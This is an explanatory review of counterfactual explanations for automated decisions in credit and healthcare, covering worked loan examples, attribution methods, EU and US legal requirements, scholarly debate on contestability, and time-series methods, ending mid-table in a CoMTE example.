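# Counterfactual explanations for decisions in healthcare and finance: proposals, legal reasons and evidence

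## What a counterfactual explanation is

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of a model's input, close to the original, for which the model gives a different output. When a bank's scoring model rejects a loan application, the explanation might be the same application with $10,000 more in income, which the model would approve. When a hospital's model classifies a patient as high-risk, the explanation might be a version of the patient's glucose record with a lower evening peak, which the model classifies as normal. The reader learns something about what the decision depended on without needing to understand the model, which may have millions of parameters. Researchers have proposed such explanations for many decisions in healthcare and finance, including decisions based on data recorded over time.

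Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) brought the idea to wide notice in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that gives the values of some variables and the resulting score, then gives other values for those variables that would have changed the score if everything else had stayed the same. Their example is a person whom a lender refuses at an annual income of £30,000 but would have accepted at £45,000. Many such statements are usually true at once, so they borrow the notion of the "closest possible world" from philosophy and say that the ideal explanation changes as little as possible. Martens and Provost had already explained document classifications in 2014 by finding sets of words whose removal would change the result, as Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) point out in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions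 made by AI Systems*.

### The formula and a loan example

Write x for the input the model received, x′ for the changed version, f(x′) for the model's output on it, y′ for the desired output and d(x, x′) for the distance between the two inputs. The explanation is then the solution of this problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

In words: of all the inputs that get the desired output, take the one nearest to the original.

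Suppose a lender looks at two features, income in thousands of dollars and the share of the applicant's credit limit in use. It computes 0.04 × income − 3 × share and approves anyone who scores at least 1. An applicant with an income of 45 and a share of 0.40 scores 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, so the lender refuses her. She is 0.4 short, and each extra thousand of income adds 0.04, so an income of 55 would bring her to 1. She could also reach 1 by paying down her cards until the share is about 0.27, which would make her score 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. Many combinations of the two changes would work too, such as an income of 50 and a share of one third.

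Which of these is nearest depends on how the distance puts dollars and shares on one scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical gap between a value in the data and the median value:

d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

A change then counts as small if the feature varies a lot from person to person. The table compares the two single-feature answers under four scalings.

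| Scaling | Distance to income 55 | Distance to share 0.27 | Nearest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, share written as a fraction | 10 | 0.13 | Lower share |
| None, share written as a percentage | 10 | 13.3 | Higher income |
| MAD of 20 for income, 0.10 for share | 0.5 | 1.33 | Higher income |
| MAD of 10 for income, 0.20 for share | 1.0 | 0.67 | Lower share |

Without scaling, writing 40% instead of 0.40 reverses the answer. With MAD scaling, two lenders that use the same formula but have different past customers would explain the same refusal differently. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) object to this in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. A year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's, and neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for the applicant.

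The explanation depends on the formula for distance as well as the scaling. Adding up absolute changes tends to concentrate the whole change in one feature. Straight-line (Euclidean) distance, which squares the changes first, spreads it across features. With the scaling in the table's third row, the nearest approved point then has an income of about 53.8 and a share of about 0.384. Wachter and colleagues illustrate the effect of a poorly chosen distance with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They looked for the smallest change that would make a prediction exactly average. For one student with an above-average prediction, unscaled squared distance changed the earlier grade average from 3.7 to −1.6, because grades span a much narrower range than exam scores and so even a large change in them added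 little to the distance. Under the MAD-weighted distance, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and only the exam score changed, from 48.0 to 32.4.

For a complicated model a computer may struggle with the strict condition f(x′) = y′. Wachter and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty:

minimise λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term grows as the output strays from the target, the distance grows as x′ moves away from x, and the weight λ sets the rate of exchange between them. They solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the output is close enough to the target. In the loan example, again with the third row's scaling and a target score of 1, a λ of 1 is so weak that the best solution is to change nothing. At 10 the solution is an income of about 53.4 and a score of 0.94, which is still a refusal; at 100 it is 54.8 and 0.99. The answer approaches 55 without ever quite arriving,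 so anyone who uses the penalised form has to check the final decision separately or aim slightly past the threshold. (Notation varies here. Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, attach λ to the distance, so a large value has the opposite effect.)

### What makes a counterfactual a good one

Researchers judge counterfactual explanations by five main criteria, which *counterfactuals* (2023), a paper on a software package of that name, sets out together.

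Validity means that the changed input gets the desired output from the model. For the refused applicant, an income of 55 is valid, but 54 is not because it scores 0.96. Proximity is closeness to the original input by the stated distance, so 55 is better than 65 on this criterion. The two criteria conflict because inputs close to the original tend to get similar outputs.

Sparsity is how few features change. The income-only answer is sparser because it changes one feature instead of two, but the Euclidean answer is closer by Euclidean distance (0.47 against 0.50). *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the field, notes this trade-off between the number of changes and their total size. The usual argument for sparsity is that people find short explanations easier to follow.

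A counterfactual is plausible if the changed input looks like data that could occur. Suppose another applicant to the same lender has an income of 20. With no card debt she would score 0.8, and she would reach 1 only at a share of about −0.07, which is impossible. Checks for plausibility differ in strictness. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) requires values to fall within the range seen in the dataset and pass an outlier test. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020), by Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, classifies other methods as those that search well-populated regions of the data and those that accept only real recorded cases. *NICE* (2021), which proposes a method built on recorded cases, describes plausibility as impossible to measure directly and cites earlier findings that it trades off against sparsity. Plausibility matters most for inputs with many parts. Wachter and colleagues observe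 that searching for a counterfactual is essentially the same computation as searching for an adversarial perturbation, a barely visible change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. The changed image is a valid counterfactual and extremely close to the original, but it is useless as an explanation.

A change is actionable if the person concerned could bring it about. Karimi and colleagues sort features into those a person can act on (a bank balance), those that can change only as a consequence of something else (a credit score) and those that are fixed (a birthplace). The refused applicant can pay down a card. It is less clear whether she can earn another $10,000, and the lender's formula contains no information about that. A plausible change is not always actionable. A student who is refused a visa may closely resemble successful applicants born elsewhere, but he cannot change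 where he was born.

### The same refusal as an attribution and as reason codes

Lenders and hospitals can also explain a model with an attribution explanation, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. For each feature, SHAP averages the difference it makes to the output over all the orders in which the features could be added.

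In a formula as simple as the lender's, a feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and a baseline value. With a baseline of zero, the applicant's income scores +1.8 and her credit use −1.2. If the baseline is instead the average applicant, with an income of 60 and credit use of 0.35, her income scores 0.04 × (45 − 60) = −0.6 and her credit use −3 × (0.40 − 0.35) = −0.15. The change of baseline turns her income from the point in her favour into the main point against her, although neither she nor the model has changed. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, show similar reversals and warn that the criteria for choosing a baseline are often unclear.

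The scores also don't show what would have reversed the decision, since a reader can't tell from −0.6 and −0.15 that either feature alone could have reversed it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give an example in which three features A₁, A₂ and A₃ all equal 1, the score is A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, and the system acts if the score is at least 1. The Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10, so A₃ looks most important. But setting A₃ to zero leaves a score of 2, which doesn't change the decision. Reversing it requires removing both A₁ and A₂. Computing Shapley values for the decision itself gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which correctly assigns A₃ no importance. However, a different system, in which removing either A₁ or A₂ is enough to reverse the decision, has the same three values.

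Reason codes are a short ranked list of the factors that counted most against an applicant. American lenders have long sent them with credit refusals. *Comment for 1002.9*, official guidance from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes two acceptable ways to choose them. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose those who only just passed had an average income of 47.5 and used an average of 0.30 of their credit limit. The applicant is 0.1 points below this group on income and 0.3 below on credit use, so credit use heads the list. She is 0.6 points below the average for all applicants on income and 0.15 below on credit use, so income heads the list if the lender uses that comparison. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so her letter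 could read "income; proportion of credit limit in use", without giving amounts or saying whether each was too high or too low.

That is less helpful than a target of $55,000 to someone who wants to reapply. Barocas and colleagues still see a case for reason codes, because they show where an applicant falls furthest short, including on features she can't change. A counterfactual identifies whatever is easiest to change, so it could lead her to believe that she had control over a decision that depended largely on something she couldn't change.

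### Three questions behind one word

People use "counterfactual" for answers to three different questions: what would change the model's output, what a person should do, and what would change the real outcome.

The formula above concerns only the model's output. Anyone with access to the model can test a counterfactual explanation by entering x′ and checking the output. As Fernández-Loría and colleagues stress, this makes the explanation far easier to establish than a cause in nature, but it also means the explanation may not show anything about causes outside the computer. Wachter and colleagues deliberately use no causal model and treat the variables as independent of one another.

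Algorithmic recourse is advice on what a person should change to reverse an unfavourable automated decision. Karimi and colleagues distinguish the profile that would have got the loan from the actions that would have produced it. If that profile has an income of 55, the applicant might get there by asking for a raise, working longer hours or changing jobs. But if the lender also counted years with the same employer, changing jobs would raise income and lower that second feature. Changes of the same size can also take different amounts of effort, as saving $500 is harder than spending it. Karimi and colleagues therefore minimise the effort of the actions instead of the distance between profiles, which requires a causal model of how one feature affects the rest.

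A change that alters the model's decision may not alter the outcome the model predicts, which for a lender is repayment. Suppose the applicant owes $4,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit. If her card company raises the limit to $15,000, the share of the limit she owes falls from 0.40 to 0.27 and the invented lender approves her, though her debt and income are the same. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call a change in the model's decision acceptance and a change in the underlying reality improvement. Their example is a hospital that screens visitors for Covid with a model that relies partly on symptoms. A visitor who takes cough drops may be admitted, but he is still just as infectious.

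In medicine, a treatment effect is the change in a real outcome that an intervention causes, and researchers who estimate treatment effects also call their predictions counterfactual. In *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, Schulam and Saria (2017) use the term this way for forecasts of how a patient would fare under different sequences of treatment. They describe a model, trained on pneumonia records, that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. The hospital had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment explained their survival. Adding asthma to a patient's record could therefore change the model's prediction from high risk to low risk. This would be a correct statement about the model, but doctors could not use it to treat the patient.

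### Who reads the explanation

The reader of a counterfactual explanation may be the person the decision is about, the professional who makes the decision, or the developer of the model. A counterfactual that is useful to one of them can be of no use to another.

Wachter and colleagues list three uses of a counterfactual explanation for the person affected by a decision: understanding the decision, contesting it, and changing something to get a better result next time. These uses call for different content. If the refused applicant actually earns $55,000, the explanation has exposed an error in her file, and she needs the error corrected rather than advice. In the law-school demonstration, the computed change for two Black students with below-average predictions included becoming white. The students cannot act on this, but it is evidence that the prediction depended on race. However, a counterfactual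 that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant. König and colleagues conclude that an explanation meant for contesting a decision must be faithful to the model, while recourse must be faithful to the real-world process that the model predicts.

A loan officer or doctor may want a different kind of explanation than an applicant does. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest that a manager who asks why the system rejected an application may be satisfied with a comparison to the average. Changing the applicant's income to the average of 60 raises her score to 1.2, enough for approval, while changing her share instead to the average of 0.35 gives a score of 0.75, still a refusal. The manager can conclude that the system denied credit because her income is below average, though a figure to aim for would be more useful to the applicant. In an example from Chukwu and colleagues,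 a physician might look at the heart trace that would have led the model to a different diagnosis and judge whether the difference makes medical sense.

Developers use counterfactuals to find faults in a model. Odd counterfactuals, like the asthma case, may be the most valuable to them because they expose patterns the model should not have learned. Chukwu and colleagues warn that a technique suited to debugging may mislead users when a system presents its results as recommendations.

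### Inputs recorded over time

The loan example has two numbers, each measured at a single point in time. A time series is a sequence of measurements of the same thing over time, such as a heart rate every minute or a card balance every month. A channel is one measured quantity in a series that has several. A year of monthly figures for income and credit use has two channels and 24 numbers. One of the standard test datasets that Chukwu and colleagues use is on epilepsy. Each case in it has three channels with 207 time points each, for a total of 621 numbers.

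The formula still applies, with x now standing for the whole recording. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose heart-rate series a model classes as "at risk", but would have classed as normal if one spike had been slightly lower. The criteria need more thought. Sparsity can mean changing few time points, one unbroken stretch or few channels. Plausibility is harder to satisfy because neighbouring values depend on one another. For example, a heart trace with a single abrupt peak may satisfy the formula but not resemble a heartbeat. Channels also depend on one another, and Schlegel and Seidl note that a method must either treat them separately or account for how they move together.

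Actionability changes the most. A borrower cannot go back and use less of her credit limit last March, so a counterfactual about her past year describes a history that the model would have accepted. Any advice has to concern the months ahead, and what she does in one month affects the next. Chukwu and colleagues give the example of a person with diabetes who eats less carbohydrate at one meal, which also changes the later glucose readings. A counterfactual that alters one reading and leaves the rest in place therefore describes a day that the patient could not have had.

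## Why lawmakers, lenders and hospitals are interested

A lender can give a refused applicant a counterfactual explanation without showing her the model. A program can find one by submitting altered applications and recording the decisions, whether the model is a short formula or a large neural network. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) give this as one reason to take counterfactuals seriously, and add that they need little computing power. Both points help to answer the objection that a general right to explanation would hold algorithms to a higher standard of openness than people expect of companies, public offices or even scientists.

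Counterfactuals also suit the question people tend to ask. Someone who wants to know why a lender refused her usually means why it refused her instead of approving her, and a counterfactual gives her an approved case to compare with her own. Huang and Grote cite psychological research suggesting that children learn, some time between the ages of five and twelve, to reason about how the past could have gone differently. Most adults should therefore be able to follow a counterfactual, though they may still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

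The third attraction is that a counterfactual seems to tell people what to do. Huang and Grote summarise two philosophical accounts of why that is valuable. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that people can plan their lives only if they can see how to avoid an unfavourable decision next time. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien argue that good advice gives people real options, as long as they can act on it and it suits their circumstances. Lenders may also like counterfactuals because advice on how to qualify can steer customers towards the finances a lender prefers, though some critics find this steering paternalistic.

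Legal duties are another reason for interest. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) cites surveys in which such duties were among the main reasons organisations adopted internal rules on explaining AI. These duties vary considerably between laws.

### Data protection law and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information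 about the logic involved", and to be told the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

Scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because that word appears only in the regulation's preamble. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this insufficient, and a second court, which had to enforce that finding, needed to know what the agency had to tell her. Its expert proposed giving her the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned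 to her on each factor, the intervals within which different data received the same value, and a list of other scores from the surrounding twelve months so that she could check the calculation.

The Court of Justice instead held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard, because most people could not understand it. In paragraph 62, the Court added that, for profiling like that in CK's case, the national court could find it sufficient to inform her "of the extent to which a variation" in her data would have changed the result.

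This comes very close to describing a counterfactual explanation, so the judgment supports the idea that one may suffice. But the Court said only that the national court "could, inter alia, find" such information adequate, which makes it one acceptable possibility and not a requirement. The Court also didn't mention proximity, plausibility or actionability. The lender in the earlier example could tell its applicant that she would have qualified with an income of $200,000, which describes a variation that leads to a different result but wouldn't help her much. The wording might equally cover a list of how far each feature moved the score.

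The Court also required an explanation that lets the person understand which of her data the organisation used. A counterfactual that changes only income doesn't show which other data were used, so a cautious lender would add a list. The explanation must also describe the assessment that the organisation actually carried out. The agency gave CK information suggesting that she was creditworthy, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite, and the Court said that the agency must explain any such difference. A counterfactual computed on a simplified copy of a model could have the same problem if the copy and the original gave different results for the applicant.

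The ruling also makes it harder to withhold information as a trade secret. An organisation that wants to do so must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when trade secrets were at stake. A counterfactual reveals less than a formula, so it may be an attractive compromise. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, which matters for methods that present a real past customer as the counterfactual. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, note that using real cases raises privacy concerns.

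In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so the agency cannot escape these duties by leaving the final decision to the lender. The position of hospitals is less certain because a doctor usually makes the final decision about treatment, which would normally take it outside Article 22. The SCHUFA reasoning might extend to a hospital that followed a risk score almost automatically, but the case was about credit. Article 22 also allows solely automated decisions based on health data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and it requires safeguards for the patient.

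### The AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation for decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), which proposes extending counterfactuals to text-generating models, cites Article 86 as a reason why explanations of individual decisions may become more important.

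Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud. Its health-related entries cover the pricing and risk assessment of health and life insurance, decisions on eligibility for public healthcare services, and the triage of emergency patients. Most diagnostic software is high-risk instead because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment under the laws in Annex I. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, explain that the duty to explain decisions to affected people applies only to Annex III systems. A customer may therefore have a right to an explanation under Article 86 if her health insurer uses a model's output to raise her premium, but a patient may not have that right if a diagnostic device misreads his heart trace.

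Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for Annex III systems until December 2027 at the latest. The proposed delay concerned the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets duties for their makers and users, while Article 86 is in a separate chapter on market surveillance. Both dates, which can be checked in the Act's current text, matter to anyone relying on the article, because a right that depends on the definition of a high-risk system may have little effect until that definition applies.

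A counterfactual alone would probably not satisfy Article 86. "With an income of $55,000 you would have been approved" identifies one main element of the decision, but leaves out whether a person reviewed the score and what else counted. The Court of Justice has not yet interpreted the article. Sovrano and colleagues scored ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties that the Act's provisions call for. DiCE, a well-known method that produces several counterfactuals for one decision, scored 5 for naming only features that influence the output and 3 for including all the features that matter. It scored 1 for stability, so similar applicants might receive quite different explanations. SHAP scored 5, 5 and 4 on the same properties. These scores are expert judgements rather than measurements. Sovrano and colleagues started with estimates by ChatGPT, revised every one after reading the literature,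 and warn that the results do not prove compliance.

Article 86 may not matter much for consumer loans. Under its third paragraph, it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and Górski argues that the revised Consumer Credit Directive does. The directive's rules apply from 20 November 2026 and cover any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, a much lower threshold than "solely" automated. Consumers can demand a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. They can also give their point of view and ask for a review. On Górski's reading, Article 86 would still matter for credit outside the directive's scope, such as mortgages.

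The directive does not define "logic", and Górski lists what the word could cover, from a bare statement that the lender used AI to a full mathematical description. A counterfactual falls somewhere between the two. It shows one effect of the processing on the decision. Because the directive's wording resembles the GDPR's, a lender could cite paragraph 62 of the Dun & Bradstreet judgment in its defence. But a counterfactual does not describe the risks of the processing, which the directive expressly mentions.

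### American credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns down an application to send the applicant a notice, normally within 30 days. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can request them. It isn't enough to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards. The official commentary says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to tell her what would have led to an approval.

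A counterfactual could even leave out the main reason. In the earlier example, credit use is the applicant's main reason when the lender compares her with people who only just passed, but under one of the scalings the nearest counterfactual changes only her income. Under Regulation B, the principal reasons are those that counted most against her, so a letter based on that counterfactual would omit one. A lender may send a counterfactual along with the principal reasons, but sending one instead of them would be a legal risk.

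The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on how these rules apply to AI, but withdrew both on 12 May 2025. Circular 2022-03 said that lenders had to give specific reasons even if their algorithms were too complex to understand. Circular 2023-03 added that lenders could not pick the closest item on the bureau's sample form if it did not reflect the real reason. The withdrawal did not change the statute or Regulation B, so lenders must still give accurate and specific reasons.

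Colorado has taken a different approach in its amended AI law, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show a customer all the data the AI used to deny her a loan or account, and give her a way to correct mistakes. The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a company may decline a request for human review (*Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, PYMNTS, 2026). A counterfactual would not satisfy the duty to show the data, because it includes only the features that change. The full data may also be more useful than a counterfactual to an applicant whose file contains an error.

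Federal regulators have concentrated on discrimination and on banks' internal controls. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that the rent and employment records lenders use to assess applicants can act as proxies in unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A counterfactual would not settle that concern, because it might correctly tell an applicant that a longer rental history would have got her the loan without showing whether rental history was a proxy for her race. If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it, according to the same article. This at least tells the applicant where to look for errors.

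Fed officials differ in emphasis. In July its top regulator, Michelle Bowman, said that banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technologies (Campbell, *Fed's Bowman*, 2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. State regulators have their own guide, which also covers generative systems that federal guidance on model risk leaves out (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026). These documents cover how examiners assess a bank's use of AI, not what a refused applicant has a right to receive.

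### Rules for medical software

No major American or EU rule on medical software requires counterfactual explanations. The closest American equivalent to a duty to explain is a condition for exempting software from device regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, and so does not have to rely primarily on them. In its guidance on this exemption, revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that developers describe the software's logic in plain language, along with the data behind it and the results of clinical validation.

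A counterfactual could help with part of that review. Suppose software recommends a reduced dose of a drug, and the counterfactual shows that the software would have recommended the standard dose if the patient's kidney function had been normal. The doctor then knows that the recommendation depended on kidney function and can judge whether that makes medical sense. She would still need to find out elsewhere what evidence supports the dosing rule and how well the software performed on patients like hers.

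The exemption is of little use for much of the data recorded over time, because another of the four conditions rules out software that analyses medical images or patterns and signals from measuring equipment. A model that reads heart traces or continuous glucose readings is therefore likely to be a device, however good its explanations are. Its maker may include counterfactuals but must still satisfy the FDA that the software is safe and effective.

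The EU's Medical Device Regulation concentrates on safety, reliability and performance. It requires instructions for use, but not an explanation of each result. For devices that count as high-risk, the AI Act also requires the maker to tell the hospital how to interpret the system's output and to design the system so that people can oversee it. The maker owes these duties to the hospital and its staff, not to the patient. A counterfactual display could help a doctor interpret a result, but the maker could choose an attribution explanation or a simpler model instead. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, derive requirements for explanation methods from the GDPR, fiduciary duties, and product safety and liability law.

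### Whether technical explanations are enough

Several legal scholars doubt that explanations computed from a model can fulfil these rights. *An Uninterpretable Right* calls such rights reassuring but misleading, because legal reasoning and machine reasoning do not match. Górski describes the result as a "regulatory fiction", in which a company complies on paper but the consumer learns nothing useful.

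Górski bases his argument on the distinction between how someone reaches a decision and how she justifies it. A judge has to set out the facts and the relevant law and show how they lead to the result, but nobody expects her to describe her moods or brain activity. If she relies on an expert, she can't simply report that the expert decided the matter. Górski thinks that a bank that buys a credit score, likewise, shouldn't simply report the score. It should tell the applicant which facts it relied on, which legal and contractual provisions apply and how the conclusion follows. He finds support in European guidelines on automated decisions, which call for organisations to explain why the data are relevant as well as which data they used.

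Górski's case is stronger against explanations that score or highlight parts of the input than against counterfactuals. In the user studies he cites, lawyers found the scores and highlights hard to interpret. A counterfactual contains no weights, and Górski himself describes counterfactuals and recourse as ways to give people something to argue with or act on. In one of his examples, an applicant learns that the lender would have approved her if she had been 50 or younger, which could support a legal complaint. Paragraph 62 also makes it difficult to argue that the GDPR always requires a full justification. But Górski's objection still applies to what a counterfactual leaves out, since "You would have been approved with $55,000" does not explain why $55,000 is a reasonable requirement.

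Huang and Grote examine the narrower question of whether a counterfactual helps someone contest a decision. They consider it enough for the information to show a serious possibility of error, so that the organisation should review the decision. A counterfactual can meet this test when it changes only something the organisation was not allowed to consider. Suppose a rejected job applicant called Kenji would have been hired with one more year of experience, and would also have been hired if he were white. If the extra year is the smaller change, a program that looks for the nearest counterfactual will report that one, but Kenji needs the one about race to challenge the decision.

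People can rarely change the characteristics that anti-discrimination law protects, so counterfactuals that offer advice tend to involve different features from those that offer grounds for complaint. A single counterfactual can't be expected to provide both. The organisation chooses which one to send, and it has little reason to pick one that invites a complaint. Sending all the relevant ones soon becomes impractical, because combinations of characteristics need checking too. A model may treat a white man differently without treating all white people or all men differently. If each characteristic has just one alternative value, checking every combination takes seven counterfactuals for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

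Freiesleben and colleagues apply a stricter test, asking what evidence should make a lender reverse its decision by its own standards. They show that a counterfactual usually doesn't provide such evidence, even when the applicant's intuitions are sound. For example, a lender might refuse an applicant with an income of 54 but be willing to accept her with 55. If the two cases are so similar that they deserve the same decision, the counterfactual shows that the lender is wrong about one of them, but not which one. The mistake might be approving her at 55. Sometimes neither decision is wrong, as when a lender refuses a 17-year-old and accepts an 18-year-old because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

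This result is consistent with Huang and Grote's example of Kenji. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside challenges to the decision maker's values and consider only whether it has judged the person correctly by its own standards. Kenji objects that the employer took his race into account, and his objection holds however well the model predicts job performance.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. An applicant can show that the lender has incorrect information about her and that the model would approve her if it were corrected. She can present relevant facts that the model did not use. Or she can show that equally good models give different decisions about her. If a lender could have trained 100 equally well-supported models, of which 70 would refuse her and 30 would approve her, then at least 30 are wrong about her, whichever decision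 is right. Unless the lender has a good reason to prefer the model it used, there is at least a 30% chance that it has made a mistake.

Both papers propose letting applicants query the model themselves. Huang and Grote suggest a limited number of queries, so that someone like Kenji could test the changes that matter to him instead of receiving whichever one the employer selects. Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to see the information held about them and to try alternative values. Each answer would describe how the model's output changes when an input changes, so this would keep much of what makes counterfactuals practical while letting the applicant, rather than the organisation, choose the question. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment confirms that people may check whether the data about them are correct, though it does not establish a right to query a model. Freiesleben and colleagues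 argue that EU law already gives individuals some rights to the evidence they need.

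## How counterfactuals are computed for time series

To compute a counterfactual, a program searches for a change to the input that would reverse the decision. With two features and a simple formula, a person can find one by hand. A day of hospital readings or two years of card balances can be changed in far more ways, and many of the changes that would reverse the decision produce a record that could never occur.

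### Why time series are harder than tables

Counterfactual methods designed for tables can work poorly on time series because there are so many possible ways to change a record. If a hospital monitor stores a patient's heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation once an hour for 24 hours, a program could change 3 × 24 = 72 values. Even if each value had only one alternative, there would be 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, versions of the record. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020), in *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tried one such method, DiCE, on recordings of 24 to 286 time points and could not get varied counterfactuals in a reasonable time.

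The usual distance measures also ignore how neighbouring values depend on each other. In a series of 100 readings, raising every reading by 1 gives a straight-line distance of 10 from the original. Alternately raising and lowering the readings by 1 gives the same distance, even though the first change is a slight shift and the second is a jitter that no patient would produce. Schlegel and Seidl describe this as a temporal blind spot in how researchers evaluate counterfactuals.

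Methods that explain the classification of a finished recording can only change past values, whereas some forecasting methods change future inputs, which people can still influence.

### Substituting values from real cases

One way to get realistic values is to copy them from someone else's record. Native Guide, a method by Delaney and colleagues, starts from the nearest unlike neighbour, which is the case most similar to the one being explained among the recorded cases that the model puts in the other class. This neighbour is already a valid counterfactual, and it is realistic because it was actually observed. But it may differ from the original at every time point, so Native Guide copies only part of it.

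To choose which part of the neighbour's record to copy, the program uses an attribution explanation that scores each time point by its contribution to the model's output. Suppose the model classes a patient's overnight heart rate as high-risk, and the highest-scoring stretch of the neighbour's record runs from 2 to 4 a.m. The program copies those readings into the patient's record and runs the model again. If the result is still high-risk, it copies longer stretches until the class changes. In the worst case, it copies the neighbour's whole record and returns that. It can start again from the next-nearest unlike neighbour to produce a different explanation.

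The spliced record may be implausible, although Delaney and colleagues say their approach guarantees plausibility because the neighbour comes from real data. If the patient's heart rate was 95 just before 2 a.m. and the neighbour's was 70 at 2 a.m., the counterfactual contains a sudden drop that neither person had. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (Kostrzewa, Galus and Zięba, 2026) lists such abrupt joins as a weakness of methods that copy segments.

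CoMTE swaps whole channels, so no channel has a join partway through. Ates, Aksar and colleagues introduced it in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (2020) to diagnose faults in supercomputers, where their monitoring system recorded 199 channels for each machine. The researchers wanted to report as few channels as possible, because an engineer shown a second recording with all 199 would not know where to look.

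In an invented example, a patient's monitor has the three channels above. The model gives her a risk of 0.82 and classes anyone at 0.50 or more as high-risk. CoMTE picks a distractor, which is a similar patient whom the model correctly classed as low-risk, and tries replacing channels in her record with the distractor's.

| Channels taken from the other patient | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
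| Heart rate | 0.74 |
| Oxygen saturation | 0.70 |
| Breathing rate | 0.61 |
| Breathing rate and heart rate | 0.55 |
| Breathing rate and oxygen saturation | 0.44 |

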